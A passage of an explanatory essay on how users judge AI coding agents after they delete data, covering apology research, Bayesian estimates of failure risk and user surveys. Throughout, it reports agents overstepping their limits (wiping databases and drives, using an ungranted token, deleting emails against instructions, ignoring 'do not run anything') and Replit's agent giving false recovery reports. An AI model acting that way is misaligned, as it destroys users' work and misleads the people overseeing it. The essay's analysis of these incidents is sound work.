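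Apology repaired trust better than denial when the accusation concerned competence, but denial worked better when it concerned integrity. The likely reason is that even skilled accountants sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one does little harm to their reputation, while honest accountants seldom falsify a return, so admitting to that seems to reveal what the person is like. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, says in WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people weigh a breach of integrity more heavily than any repentance that follows. However, denial worked worse than apology if evidence of guilt turned up later.

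For an agent, deleting the wrong folder by mistake is closer to a failure of competence, while using a credential that nobody gave it is closer to a failure of integrity, meaning respect for what the user authorised. On this pattern, the PocketOS agent's confession should have made Crane trust it less, and he did treat the confession as damning. But a denial would have been far worse for him, because he would have lost time finding out what had happened. Kim and colleagues measured how willing people were to trust the applicant, and the response that gains the most trust may come from a party that doesn't deserve it.

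Companies face the same choice between apology and denial. Fuoli et al. note that crisis communication specialists have generally advised companies to apologise, whereas experiments on trust between individuals found that denial works better after some violations. Amazon denied that AI had caused its outages, and Replit's chief executive called his company's failure unacceptable. Either response might have been the best one for the company's reputation, so customers learn little about future risk from the company's choice.

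### Why a false statement is harder to repair

Deception makes repair harder still. In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) used a laboratory game in which participants decided each round whether to entrust money to a partner who was selfish at first and later reliable. A consistent run of trustworthy actions restored trust in a partner who had only been selfish, but trust never fully recovered if the partner had also deceived them, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of good behaviour. A promise to change sped up recovery considerably, but less so when the partner had lied.

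Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, illustrates the difference with a friend who borrows a rented film. You might lend him another if he forgot to return the first, but you would be more reluctant if he said he had returned it and you then saw it on top of his television.

Lemkin minded the false statements by Replit's agent more than the deletion, though the agent may not have deceived him the way a person would. Users normally rely on an agent's reports so that they don't have to check all of its work. If the reports are unreliable, they have to check the work itself, which uses up some of the time that delegation saved. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that all AIs "lie" and that this is as much a feature as a bug.

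The research may apply more directly to vendors, since people run them. A customer who concludes that a company knowingly sold a safeguard it didn't have has good reason to doubt its next promise. Crane came close to this view when he told critics that the vendors say they have safeguards "but they are not there". He still warmed to Railway, but by then it had returned his data, so he had more than a promise to rely on.

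### Explanations and repeated failures

Explanations seem to work slowly. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help. Half of the players saw only "I'm busy," while the other half learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. The robot returned after 30 seconds, and players rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

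The explanation did little to limit the initial drop in trust, but players who received it regained almost all of that trust by the end of the game. Their average trust fell from 7.95 to 4.74, then rose to 7.89. Among players who received no explanation, it fell from 8.11 to 4.26, then rose to only 6.21.

This result is encouraging for vendors that explain themselves, but the players learned that the robot had been rescuing somebody, so arguably it had not failed at all. An explanation of a deletion usually confirms that something did fail. The explanation might also have achieved little if the robot had not gone back to helping straight away.

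Webb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and gave one of several reasons. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. This should make users careful, because a vendor has some choice about which cause to mention first. In his statement to ABC News, Cooper first named a "rogue customer AI" with an all-powerful token, then mentioned that Railway's older command lacked the delay. As far as anyone can tell, all of this was true, but an explanation that blames circumstances is persuasive whether or not they were the main cause.

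Apologies and other verbal repairs also lose their effect with repetition. Esterwood and Robert (2023) had a robot violate people's trust several times and followed each violation with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. According to Webb and colleagues, none of these fully restored trust. They add that the robot may have failed again too soon for trust to recover, so the experiment does not show that repair becomes impossible. Still, users can reasonably discount a second apology for the same fault, because the second failure is evidence that whatever followed the first one did not work.

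### An apology from an agent that starts afresh

Agents apologise readily. The one that deleted 48,218 files from a developer's computer did so too, as TechRadar reports. People do have preferences among such apologies. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologised and then gave a correct answer. It either suggested careers based on a gender stereotype, invented a citation or got the time of a reservation wrong. Each participant compared three kinds of apology for each mistake:

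- A rote apology was only "I'm sorry".
- An explanatory apology added a cause, such as a confusion over time zones.
- An empathic apology acknowledged the trouble the mistake might have caused.

Participants preferred the explanatory apology overall, but they preferred the empathic one after the stereotyped advice and had no clear preference after the invented citation. In about half of the comments from people who chose an explanation, they said they valued having one. About 12% of those who rejected one thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. Participants were less inclined to trust the chatbot's next answer after it invented a citation than after it gave the wrong time.

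These results show which apology people preferred, but not that any apology made people rely on the chatbot more. Participants all read about a fictional user, and none saw a version without an apology. The chatbot also always corrected its mistake at once, which an agent that has deleted the only copy of a database can't do.

The paper also draws on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology between people. Its twelve features include an accurate record of what happened, acceptance of responsibility, and a commitment not to do it again. An agent can supply an accurate record, provided the user checks it against the logs, but it is poorly placed to commit to not repeating the mistake.

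A language model does not normally learn from a conversation, because training sets the numbers that determine how it responds and later use does not change them. The next session starts with the same model and whatever text the software gives it, such as the vendor's instructions, a file of project rules and, in some products, notes from earlier sessions. Unless somebody adds the lesson to that text, or the software saves it automatically, an agent that apologised in one session starts the next with no record of the apology. The vendor might use the failure to train a later model, but the user cannot know whether it did.

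A saved lesson helps most when the agent lacked a fact. A note that a particular token works on production, for example, could prevent another bad guess. A lesson helps less when the agent already had the right instruction and did not follow it. In its confession, the PocketOS agent quoted a rule against guessing and another against running destructive Git commands unless the user asks. The Git rule didn't strictly cover actions on a hosting service, so a broader rule might have made some difference. But the rule against guessing did apply, and saving it again would do little to protect a production database.

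An agent can accept an instruction and then fail to follow it in the same session. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug.

### Whether an apologetic model behaves better afterwards

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models act on their apologies. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player does better by defecting, whatever the other player chooses, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the standard version of the experiment, two players who cooperated received 2 penalty points each, and two who defected received 6 each. If only one defected, the defector received none and the cooperator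 received 10.

The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, with a message of up to 30 words and a reason chosen from a list. After seeing the other's message, each chose its next move. The researchers ran 8,640 games across Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3.

Whether an apology predicted more or less cooperation depended on the model. After exploiting a cooperative partner, Claude cooperated about 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated less often if it had apologised (about 49% of the time) than if it had not (94%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising for their own defection, but they apologised almost every time, so there were very few cases without an apology for comparison.

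The models' stated reasons were no better a guide to what happened next. When a player that had exploited its partner gave repairing trust as its reason, the next round ended in mutual cooperation about 74% of the time for Claude and 23% for Mistral. Some messages also contradicted the player's next move. In one game, a Claude player proposed mutual cooperation and then defected. In another, a Claude player called the defecting option cooperation, so at least some of these mismatches may come from confusing the two options rather than from strategy.

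In a second experiment, a player that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. Doing so didn't make Claude's apologies more reliable. After Claude exploited its partner and apologised, both players cooperated in 3 of the 14 games where it took on points and 9 of the 16 where it didn't. GPT-5.5 took on points in 29 of 30 such games, and both players then cooperated in all 29. Mistral took on points in all 30 of its games, but both players then cooperated in only one.

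A penalty point in a game is very different from the loss of a production database. The models also chose when to apologise, so the experiment can't show that apologising caused anything. Still, given its results, it is unsafe to assume that an apologetic agent will be more careful. To know what a given model's apology predicts, a user would need a record of how that model behaves after apologising, and she could then judge the behaviour directly and ignore the apology.

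### Whether a good recovery can leave users happier than no failure

Research on customer service offers a more optimistic idea, the service recovery paradox, in which a customer whose problem a company handles very well may end up more satisfied than one who never had a problem. *Service Recovery Paradox* (de Matos, Henrique and Rossi, 2007), a meta-analysis of the existing studies, found that, on average, the effect held for satisfaction. It found no significant effect on whether customers intended to buy again, on what they told other people, or on the company's image.

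So a very good recovery may please customers without making them more loyal. Much of the research was on services such as hotels and restaurants, where a company can often put things right with a free meal or a better room. A software company can't give back a weekend in which its customers' businesses had no bookings. Ashktorab and colleagues also cite work suggesting that compensation alone may satisfy people more at first, while acknowledging and explaining the failure does more for their trust and willingness to return. Replit promised Lemkin a refund, which may have pleased him, but he gave quite different reasons for staying.

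Within days, Crane went from warning people off Railway to praising it, but he also wrote that he had always loved the service. This suggests that his opinion returned to its old level rather than rising above it, as the paradox predicts. Nobody measured his satisfaction before the deletion, and no single case can confirm the paradox without that measurement.

A customer can still have good reason to think better of a company after a recovery. Crane learned that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site and can restore from them in half an hour, which a customer who had never lost anything might not know. He also learned that he could wait more than a day to find out whether those backups would help him. Both facts help him judge how bad the next loss would be, but not how likely an agent is to cause one.

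### Questions to ask about a repair

A user can feel better for good reasons or bad ones, so it helps to set the feeling aside and look at what has changed:

- Would the same command still destroy the data? It is often possible to test this safely. A Railway customer could create an empty volume, delete it through the API and try to bring it back.
- Does the repair work if the model ignores its instructions? Railway's delay does, while an apology or a new line in a rules file does not.
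- Which causes are still there? PocketOS could remove the powerful token from its computer by itself. It could not change an agent's readiness to use such a token, and would have to ask Cursor or Anthropic what they had done about it.
- Can the agent cause the same loss by another route? A delay on deleting volumes does not help if the agent connects to the database and empties its tables, because the volume itself is still there.
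- Is the repair finished? Railway had already put the delay in place when it described it, but it had only promised to look again at how customers choose their tokens.
- Would the user accept this repair if it had come with no apology, refund or call from the chief executive? If she would not, she should find out what is still missing before she gives the agent its access back.

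## Calculating whether delegation is still worth the risk

Even a good repair usually leaves some chance of another deletion, so the user has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The experiments on trust help predict how she will feel about that risk, but they don't show whether the feeling is justified. She can check it against a short calculation.

### The expected-loss rule

A task is worth delegating when:

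value saved > supervision cost + (probability of a destructive failure × loss if it happens)

The value of delegating is mostly the time the user saves by not doing the task herself. Supervising the agent takes time, which she spends reading plans, approving commands and checking results. The expected loss is what deletions would cost her per session, averaged over many sessions. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $20,000 in a session is an expected loss of $20.

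The rule leaves out the damage a deletion has already done, because that damage is the same whether or not she delegates again. The deletion still matters as evidence that the agent fails more often than she thought and sometimes, as with Grigorev's vanished snapshots, that a failure is more harmful than she thought.

Most users can roughly estimate the value that delegation saves and the size of a loss. The probability of a loss is much harder to estimate, because few people have seen their own agent destroy data more than once.

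### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Suppose a user has run 399 sessions without losing anything. Dividing failures by sessions gives a failure rate of zero, which would justify trusting the agent with anything. If session 400 destroys her database, the same division gives 1 in 400, a figure that depends entirely on one event. The Beta-binomial estimate is less extreme in both cases because it combines her record with a prior, which is what she believed before she had a record.

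The prior has two numbers, *a* and *b*. She can think of *a* as the number of imaginary sessions that destroyed data and *b* as the number that did not. Beta(1, 999) means she starts as if she had already seen one deletion in 1,000 sessions. Beta(10, 9,990) implies the same rate but with more certainty, because it represents 10,000 imaginary sessions, so a few hundred real ones will hardly shift her estimate.

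If she then runs *n* real sessions and *k* of them destroy data, she adds the real sessions to the imaginary ones:

estimated rate = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

Adding works because of the shape of the curve behind the prior. For each possible failure rate p, the height of the Beta curve is proportional to:

pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

If every session has the same chance of failure and none affects another, the probability of her particular record is:

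pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Bayes' rule says to multiply the two, which gives:

pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

This is another Beta curve, with a replaced by a + k and b by b + n − k, and its average is the estimated rate above. Guo and Yang's formula for trust also uses a Beta curve, but to describe how a person feels about a machine rather than how often the machine fails.

### A worked example

Mara, a hypothetical user, runs an online shop. Each session with her agent saves her $80 of work. She has no independent backup, and permanently losing the shop's database would cost her $100,000. For simplicity, this example assumes that supervising the agent costs her nothing.

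She starts with the prior Beta(1, 999). After 399 clean sessions, her estimated failure rate is 1/1,399 and her expected loss is about $71 per session. That is about $9 less than $80, so delegation is worth the risk. It would not be if she also counted $10 per session for the time she spends supervising.

Then, in session 400, the agent destroys the database. Her estimate of the risk becomes 2/1,400, and once she has rebuilt the shop and has as much to lose as before, her expected loss is about $143. Delegation is no longer worth the risk, so stopping now would not be algorithm aversion.

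She could also set up an independent backup. Suppose that with one, a deletion would cost her $5,000 in lost trade and repair work instead of $100,000. The agent is just as likely to delete the database, but her expected loss per session falls to about $7, well below the $80 she saves by delegating. The backup is therefore worth having as long as it costs less than about $73 per session.

Her prior strongly affects these results. The table repeats the sum with Beta(1, 99), which expects one deletion in 100 sessions and gives way to the real record sooner:

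| Expected loss per session | Prior Beta(1, 999) | Prior Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first session | $100 | $1,000 |
| After 399 clean sessions | $71 | $200 |
| After session 400 destroys the data | $143 | $400 |
| The same, with the backup | $7 | $20 |

With the weaker prior, delegating without a backup would have been worth the risk only after more than 1,150 clean sessions, which Mara never reached. Even with the stronger prior, it was not worth the risk for the first 250 sessions. So whether she was right to delegate before the deletion depends largely on the prior she started with. Her prior matters much less afterwards, because under either one she should stop if she has no backup and continue if she has one.

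The prior also determines how strongly she reacts to the deletion. Both priors contain a single imaginary failure, so one real failure doubles the estimate. Under Beta(10, 9,990), the same deletion would raise her expected loss only from $96 to $106. Two users who disagree sharply about how much one deletion matters may therefore both be reasoning correctly from different priors.

The loss can vary as much as the probability. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, OpenAI Codex user lasertiger put the cost of a failure at more than $10,000. If Mara had only $10,000 at stake, her expected loss after the deletion would be about $14, and she could keep delegating without a backup.

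### What a clean record can establish

Someone who distrusts priors can use the rule of three, which relies only on the record. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* sessions, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean run. If the agent has probability p of failing in each session, the chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/p. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 sessions. An agent with that failure rate would complete 3,000 sessions without a failure only one time in 20, so a user who has seen that many clean sessions can be fairly confident that her agent fails less often than that.

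By this rule, Mara's 399 clean sessions show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 133. At that rate, her expected loss would be about $750. An agent that destroyed data once in every 200 sessions would still have about a 14% chance of completing 399 sessions without doing so. Delegation therefore looked worthwhile mostly because of her prior, not the agent's record.

The rule of three no longer applies once a failure has occurred, and she needs more sessions to reach the same confidence. With one deletion on record, she would need about 4,700 sessions to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which would take nearly two years at ten sessions a working day.

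### When the average is the wrong guide

An expected loss is an average over many sessions, so it is misleading if a single loss would keep the user from running the rest. Suppose each session saved Mara $200 instead of $80. Under the rule, she would then continue after the deletion without a backup, because $200 is more than $143. Over the next 400 sessions she would save $80,000, but she would also have about a 40% chance of losing the database again. If her business could not survive another $100,000 loss, losing the database would close the shop, and the $80,000 would include savings from sessions she never got to run.

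If a user couldn't survive a potential loss, she should first reduce the possible damage to something she could survive, and only then ask whether delegation is worth the risk. If she can't, she shouldn't give the agent access to that data, even if the average outcome looks favourable.

### Why sessions are not alike

The Beta-binomial estimate assumes that every session carries the same risk, which is badly wrong for agents. TechRadar reports that ten of eleven repair jobs went smoothly for the developer who lost 48,218 files. Only the eleventh involved folders that led to the live files, so the first ten gave almost no information about its risk.

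Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, measured how much such a hazard raises the risk of harm. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, in 108 versions, nearly all with a matched control that lacked only the feature blamed for the harm. In their version of the Replit deletion, the agent had to fix a bug in an app whose tests used the production database. In the control, the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across the rebuilt incidents, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, compared with at most 1% without it.

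The researchers made sure a hazard was present, so those percentages are not failure rates for ordinary work. But they show that an average can hide a high risk in a few sessions. Suppose one in 200 of Mara's sessions contains such a hazard, and the agent destroys the data in a quarter of those. Her overall rate is 1 in 800, for an expected loss of $125 per session. In the hazardous sessions, however, the expected loss is $25,000, and in the others it is close to zero. If she can recognise the hazardous sessions, she should do them herself and delegate the rest.

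She may not recognise these sessions, since neither Lemkin nor Grigorev knew about the hazard he faced. A clean record would not reveal them either, because with only two among her first 400 sessions, she would have a better than even chance of getting through both without a loss.

Problems also tend to cluster across sessions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched logs of developers working with coding agents for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. After a session with such a moment, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of containing one, compared with 34% otherwise. Most of these problems were minor, but if deletions also cluster, the sessions just after one are riskier than the average suggests, at least until the user removes the cause.

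### When the vendor replaces the model

A user would struggle to collect nearly two years of clean sessions with the same model, because the vendor will probably have replaced it by then, perhaps several times. A new model may be better overall and still fail in ways the user has not learned to expect.

In an experiment in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019), people worked with an AI adviser for 150 rounds and gradually learned when it was likely to be wrong. Halfway through, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. Teams did better when the new version kept the old pattern of errors, but they did worse than before when it made new kinds of error, despite its higher accuracy.

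Newer models are not always more careful with data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes and data. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites, its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, and the smallest GPT-5.6 model scored 0.73. Some of the difference may be because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to work without the extra cautionary instructions it had previously given its models. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

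Users reported deleted files soon after GPT-5.6 was released in July 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the model, running without a sandbox, tried to change a setting that pointed to a temporary folder and accidentally wiped the user's whole home folder. According to *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, a developer named Bruno Lemos lost a production database and wrote that this had never happened to him with any other model. His experience with other models was presumably as good as he said, but he could not have predicted the new model's fault from it.

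A later version can also be safer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer caused harm in five rebuilt incidents where at least four of the first five models they tested had done so.

A user can allow for a model update by counting old sessions at less than full value. If the vendor had replaced Mara's model just after her 399 clean sessions, she might have counted each one as a tenth of a session. Her expected loss would then have risen from $71 to $96, and delegation would no longer have been worth the risk, even though nothing had gone wrong. The discount has to apply to failures too. If the new model arrived just after the deletion, counting the deletion as a tenth of a failure would bring her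 expected loss to about $106, compared with $143 for the old model. Nobody knows the right fraction, which probably depends on how different the new model is. But a user who dismisses a deletion because "that was the old version" should also dismiss most of the old version's successes.

### Comparing the agent with a person

So far the calculation has left out the risk that Mara deletes data herself when she does the work by hand. On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was repairing a standby copy of the company's main database. The repair required emptying the data folder on the standby server, but the engineer emptied the one on the live server by mistake. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) says the engineer stopped the command after a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone.

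The daily backups had also been failing because they used the wrong version of the database software, and the mail system had rejected the warning emails. Most of the data survived only because an engineer had made a copy about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab permanently lost the changes made since that copy. It estimated that these affected at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

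Most of this could describe a deletion by an agent: the command was right for one system and ran on another, and the backups had never been through a test. The fair comparison is therefore with the risk of doing the job by hand:

value saved > supervision cost + (agent's failure rate − person's failure rate) × loss

If Mara would destroy the database herself once in 5,000 sessions, her own expected loss is $20. After the deletion, the expected loss added by using the agent is then $123 instead of $143, which is still more than $80. She would have to make such a mistake about once in 1,600 sessions for delegating without a backup to be worthwhile again. GitLab's case doesn't provide a human error rate, because it is one deletion among an unknown number of repairs. A tired person doing an unfamiliar job at midnight is presumably much more likely to make such a mistake than the same person following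 a routine.

GitLab concentrated on making it clearer which server an engineer was using and on making recovery fast and well tested, rather than trying to block dangerous commands. These measures mainly reduce the loss from a mistake, as Mara's backup does, and they help whether a person or an agent makes it.

### Why counts of incidents do not give a rate

A user without a long record of her own can't calculate the probability of data loss from published incidents alone, because she also needs the number of sessions in which an agent could have destroyed data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data-security company Cyera, reviewed 7,246 reports and verified 344 cases of damage by AI systems in organisations. No outside attacker was involved in 188 of these, and the study classed 65 incidents as deletion or destruction of code. These figures show that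 agents destroy data in real businesses, but the study doesn't give the number of sessions. If the 65 deletions came from 100,000 sessions, the rate would be about 1 in 1,500, and the expected loss with $100,000 at stake would be $65 per session. If they came from 100 million sessions, the rate would be about 1 in 1.5 million, and the expected loss would be less than seven cents.

The count of deletions is uncertain too. Halamish and Tokarev think that organisations do not disclose many incidents, which would make the true number higher. They found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their collection, with incidents without an attacker rising from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. These increases could mean that agents became more dangerous, that more people used them,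 or that more people reported what went wrong.

Percentages can mislead in the same way. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) reports that 31.1% of the incidents it analysed involved data loss. Because the analysis covered only cases where something had already gone wrong, this figure doesn't mean that an agent loses data in nearly a third of its sessions.

Vendors could supply the missing number, since they know how many sessions their customers run. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases and that this was extremely rare, but the article doesn't include the number of cases or sessions.

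The best available rate comes from Tang and colleagues, who counted both the damage and the sessions. In 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 projects, they found 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse, or about one per 1,870 sessions. With so few episodes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,700. The figure is too high for Mara's purpose in one respect, because the 11 episodes include damage such as publishing a release without permission. It is too low in another, because the researchers could only see damage that a developer complained about in the conversation, and would miss an empty table found a week later. An AI model graded the severity of each episode and agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. The sessions end in April 2026, before the current models.

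Even so, it is a better starting point than a guess. If Mara used it as her prior, treating it as one failure in 1,870 imaginary sessions, her expected loss would be $44 after the 399 clean sessions and $88 after the deletion. Without a backup, that $88 would slightly exceed the benefit of delegating. With a backup, her expected loss would be about $4.

Users can also keep their own count, as one developer did in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026). The log covers about six weeks of work with coding agents in autumn 2026, plus a few incidents from outside that period, and lists 118 failures, six of them destructive or risky actions. For part of the period, the developer also reviewed records of 74 sessions, in which a safety script had blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete a folder and its contents. Dividing the six actions by the 74 sessions would not give a rate, because the two counts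 cover different dates. But blocked commands are much more common than disasters, so a user who records them along with the number of sessions can notice a change in the agent's behaviour without waiting for another disaster.

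## Choosing to stop, restrict or continue

A user who has lost data has more options than the yes-or-no decision in the calculation. She can stop using agents, switch to another product, keep the agent but restrict its tasks or access, or carry on as before. Some people combine these options. Lemkin tried a competitor for a day and then stayed with Replit for simpler apps, while Grigorev kept Claude Code but no longer let it execute Terraform commands.

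Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions, and found something close to all four responses among them. These companions were agents set up as a friend or romantic partner, with a memory, scheduled activity and sometimes access to files and accounts. One woman's agent had modified files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection, so she let it read her files but no longer change them. Another woman's agent kept choosing the wrong tool. She tried different prompts and fewer tools, never found the cause, and gradually talked less to Claude and more to GPT. A third put her companion aside for a period after repairs failed to restore the personality she knew. A fourth left some bugs unfixed and carried on, saying that they affected her mood a little but not the relationship.

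Only the first of these cases involved damage to files. The interviews can't show how common each response is, because the researchers looked for people with a sustained relationship with their agent, which would have excluded anyone who deleted their companion after its first accident. Companions are also unusually hard to replace. Their users would lose a familiar personality as well as a tool, whereas a developer who switches coding agents has less to give up.

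The timing of the read-only restriction is probably less specific to companions. Feng and colleagues found that participants typically set enforced limits after a breakdown. Until then, they often relied on prompts or an understanding that the agent would ask first.

### Three deletions and what the users did next

In late 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity ran a delete command on a user's whole D: drive while trying to clear the cache of an app it was helping him with. He had been working in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. Afterwards he warned other people about that mode, but said he still loved Google and used all its products. That loyalty to the company doesn't tell us whether he gave Antigravity access to another drive, and what he did next is unclear.

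The user whose files Gemini CLI destroyed in July 2025 was a product manager trying out coding agents. The folder he wanted to reorganise was named "claude-code-experiments", so he had evidently already tried a competitor. He could easily have gone back to it, but it is unclear whether he did.

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, without her approval. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and had told it to suggest which emails to delete or archive but do nothing until she confirmed. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. By her account, the agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation, and her instruction was lost in the process. She called it a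 rookie mistake. She doesn't seem to have said whether she gave the agent access to her real inbox again.

Yue's case also shows a problem with restricting an agent by sending it back to the test inbox until it earns more trust. The test inbox was too small to trigger the compression, so the agent could have kept succeeding there for months without the fault appearing.

All three stories stop at this point, which is typical because a person's choice of software two months after a deletion is rarely news.

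### Why public accounts can mislead about staying and leaving

People tend to post while they are angry, so their first posts may not show whether they will stop using a product. Lemkin said he would never trust Replit again but was still using it days later. Crane, whose opinion of Railway recovered about as quickly, also stayed.

The opposite error comes from selective reporting of what users do later. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane each have an audience, so their later choices are on record, but each also has stronger professional reasons than most people to keep using agents. An accountant who loses a folder, uninstalls the agent and goes back to working by hand is unlikely to be reported on.

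People who quit also leave the places where researchers collect data. Nearly half of the Reddit posts in which Mittal and colleagues identified a failure came from a Claude community, and someone who has given up on Claude has little reason to keep posting there. These errors go in different directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Whether a user counts as having stopped or continued depends on what a study measures. If the Gemini CLI user went back to Claude Code, Google lost a customer, but he kept delegating to agents. He would count as leaving in a study of cancelled subscriptions and as staying in a study of whether people still use agents.

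### Living through a failure and imagining one

The survey by Mittal and colleagues comes closest to systematic evidence on whether people delegate again. Of its 23 kinds of failure, Reddit users most often reported agents that kept running without making progress (15.4% of instances), followed by agents that ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%). Agents bypassed a security control in only 1.3% of instances.

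In July and August 2026, the 73 participants each read scenarios for five of these kinds of failure. For each one, they said whether it had happened to them and, if not, whether they found it plausible. They then rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again. Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from participants who had experienced the failure, 114 from participants who had not but found it plausible, and 64 from participants who found it implausible.

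On a five-point scale, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who only found it plausible, and their willingness to delegate again was 0.87 points higher. Compared with people who found the failure implausible, the differences were 0.84 and 0.98 points. All four differences are large for a five-point scale.

Mittal and colleagues compare this to the description-experience gap, a finding from research on risky choices that people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it through experience. The comparison is natural but inexact. In the usual experiments, people who learn by experience often underrate a rare loss because they have seldom or never seen it happen. The experienced participants in this survey had all seen the failure at least once. They may have taken it lightly simply because they had dealt with it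 and knew how much work that took.

A less reassuring possible explanation is survivorship bias. The researchers deliberately recruited frequent users, who rated how often they used agents at 4.73 out of 5 on average, so the sample excluded anyone who had quit after a bad failure. Suppose 100 people experience the same failure. Sixty keep using agents and would rate their willingness to delegate at 4, while the other 40 stop using them and would rate it at 1. The true average is 2.8, but a survey of current users would include only the 60 and average 4. If people who have only imagined the failure average 3.1, experiencing it would appear to make users more willing to delegate when it actually made them slightly less willing.

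Survivorship can still bias the results even though each participant rated several failures, which let the analysis account for some people being more willing to continue in general. Users who would quit over a bypassed security control leave the sample once they experience one, while those who haven't yet experienced one remain and report that it would deter them. The survey would then find that failures people have experienced deter them less than failures they haven't, even if no one's attitude ever changed.

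Survivorship bias matters more when more people quit. In the example, about 30% would have to quit to account for the whole difference between 3.1 and 4. That seems unlikely when an agent flatters its user, which most people who rated flattery had experienced, but much more plausible when an agent destroys a year of work. So the result is probably sound for everyday annoyances but a poor guide to what people do after a serious loss.

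Data deletion is not one of the catalogue's 23 kinds, which adds to the doubt. Deleting files and dropping tables appear only as examples of taking a consequential step without asking. A deletion could fall under several headings. For example, Lemkin's agent ignored an instruction and then gave a false report about recovery, while the agent that emptied the D: drive went far beyond its task. The ratings also don't separate a deleted scratch file from a deleted company database, so a participant who ticked "experienced" may have had the scratch file in mind.

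Bypassing a security control deterred participants more than the other kinds of failure. They rated its seriousness at 4.24 and their willingness to delegate after it at 2.14, about 0.9 points lower than for the other kinds. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it, so most were imagining it. Still, the result suggests that how an agent deletes data may matter as much as what is lost. The PocketOS agent did something close to bypassing a control when it went looking for a token that nobody had given it. Users might be less put off by an agent that deletes the wrong folder while using only the access it was meant to have, even if the folder was worth more.

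### What users change when they carry on

Mittal and colleagues also asked participants what they would do about each failure, immediately and in the longer term. Changing the agent's instructions was the most common longer-term remedy, making up 36% of those proposed. People tended to change the agent's permissions (which tools it could use or what it could do without asking) when it had overstepped its authority, and to check the results by hand when it had misreported its work or gamed a test.

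One participant's agent made changes beyond the task. The participant looked through them all, discarded the whole session's work and redid the intended fix by hand. Afterwards, the participant spelled out the limits of each task and reviewed the actual changes before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary. Yet the same person rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. The seriousness scores may therefore understate how much users lose in these failures.

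People who had experienced a failure proposed more instructions and more checking by hand, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to propose changing permissions. Mittal and colleagues describe the first group as more pragmatic. That seems fair for most of the catalogue, because adding a line to a rules file takes a minute and leaves the user no worse off if the agent sometimes ignores it.

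For deletions, though, the people who were only imagining a failure had the better idea, which was to restrict the agent. Yue and Lemkin had both given their agents the right instruction, and the agents deleted data anyway. A user who has fixed a dozen small problems by rewording her instructions may well try the same after a large one, because it has usually worked. The woman who made her companion read-only chose the kind of restriction that relatively few experienced users in the survey proposed, and it doesn't depend on the agent remembering anything.

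### Regretting an action that went well

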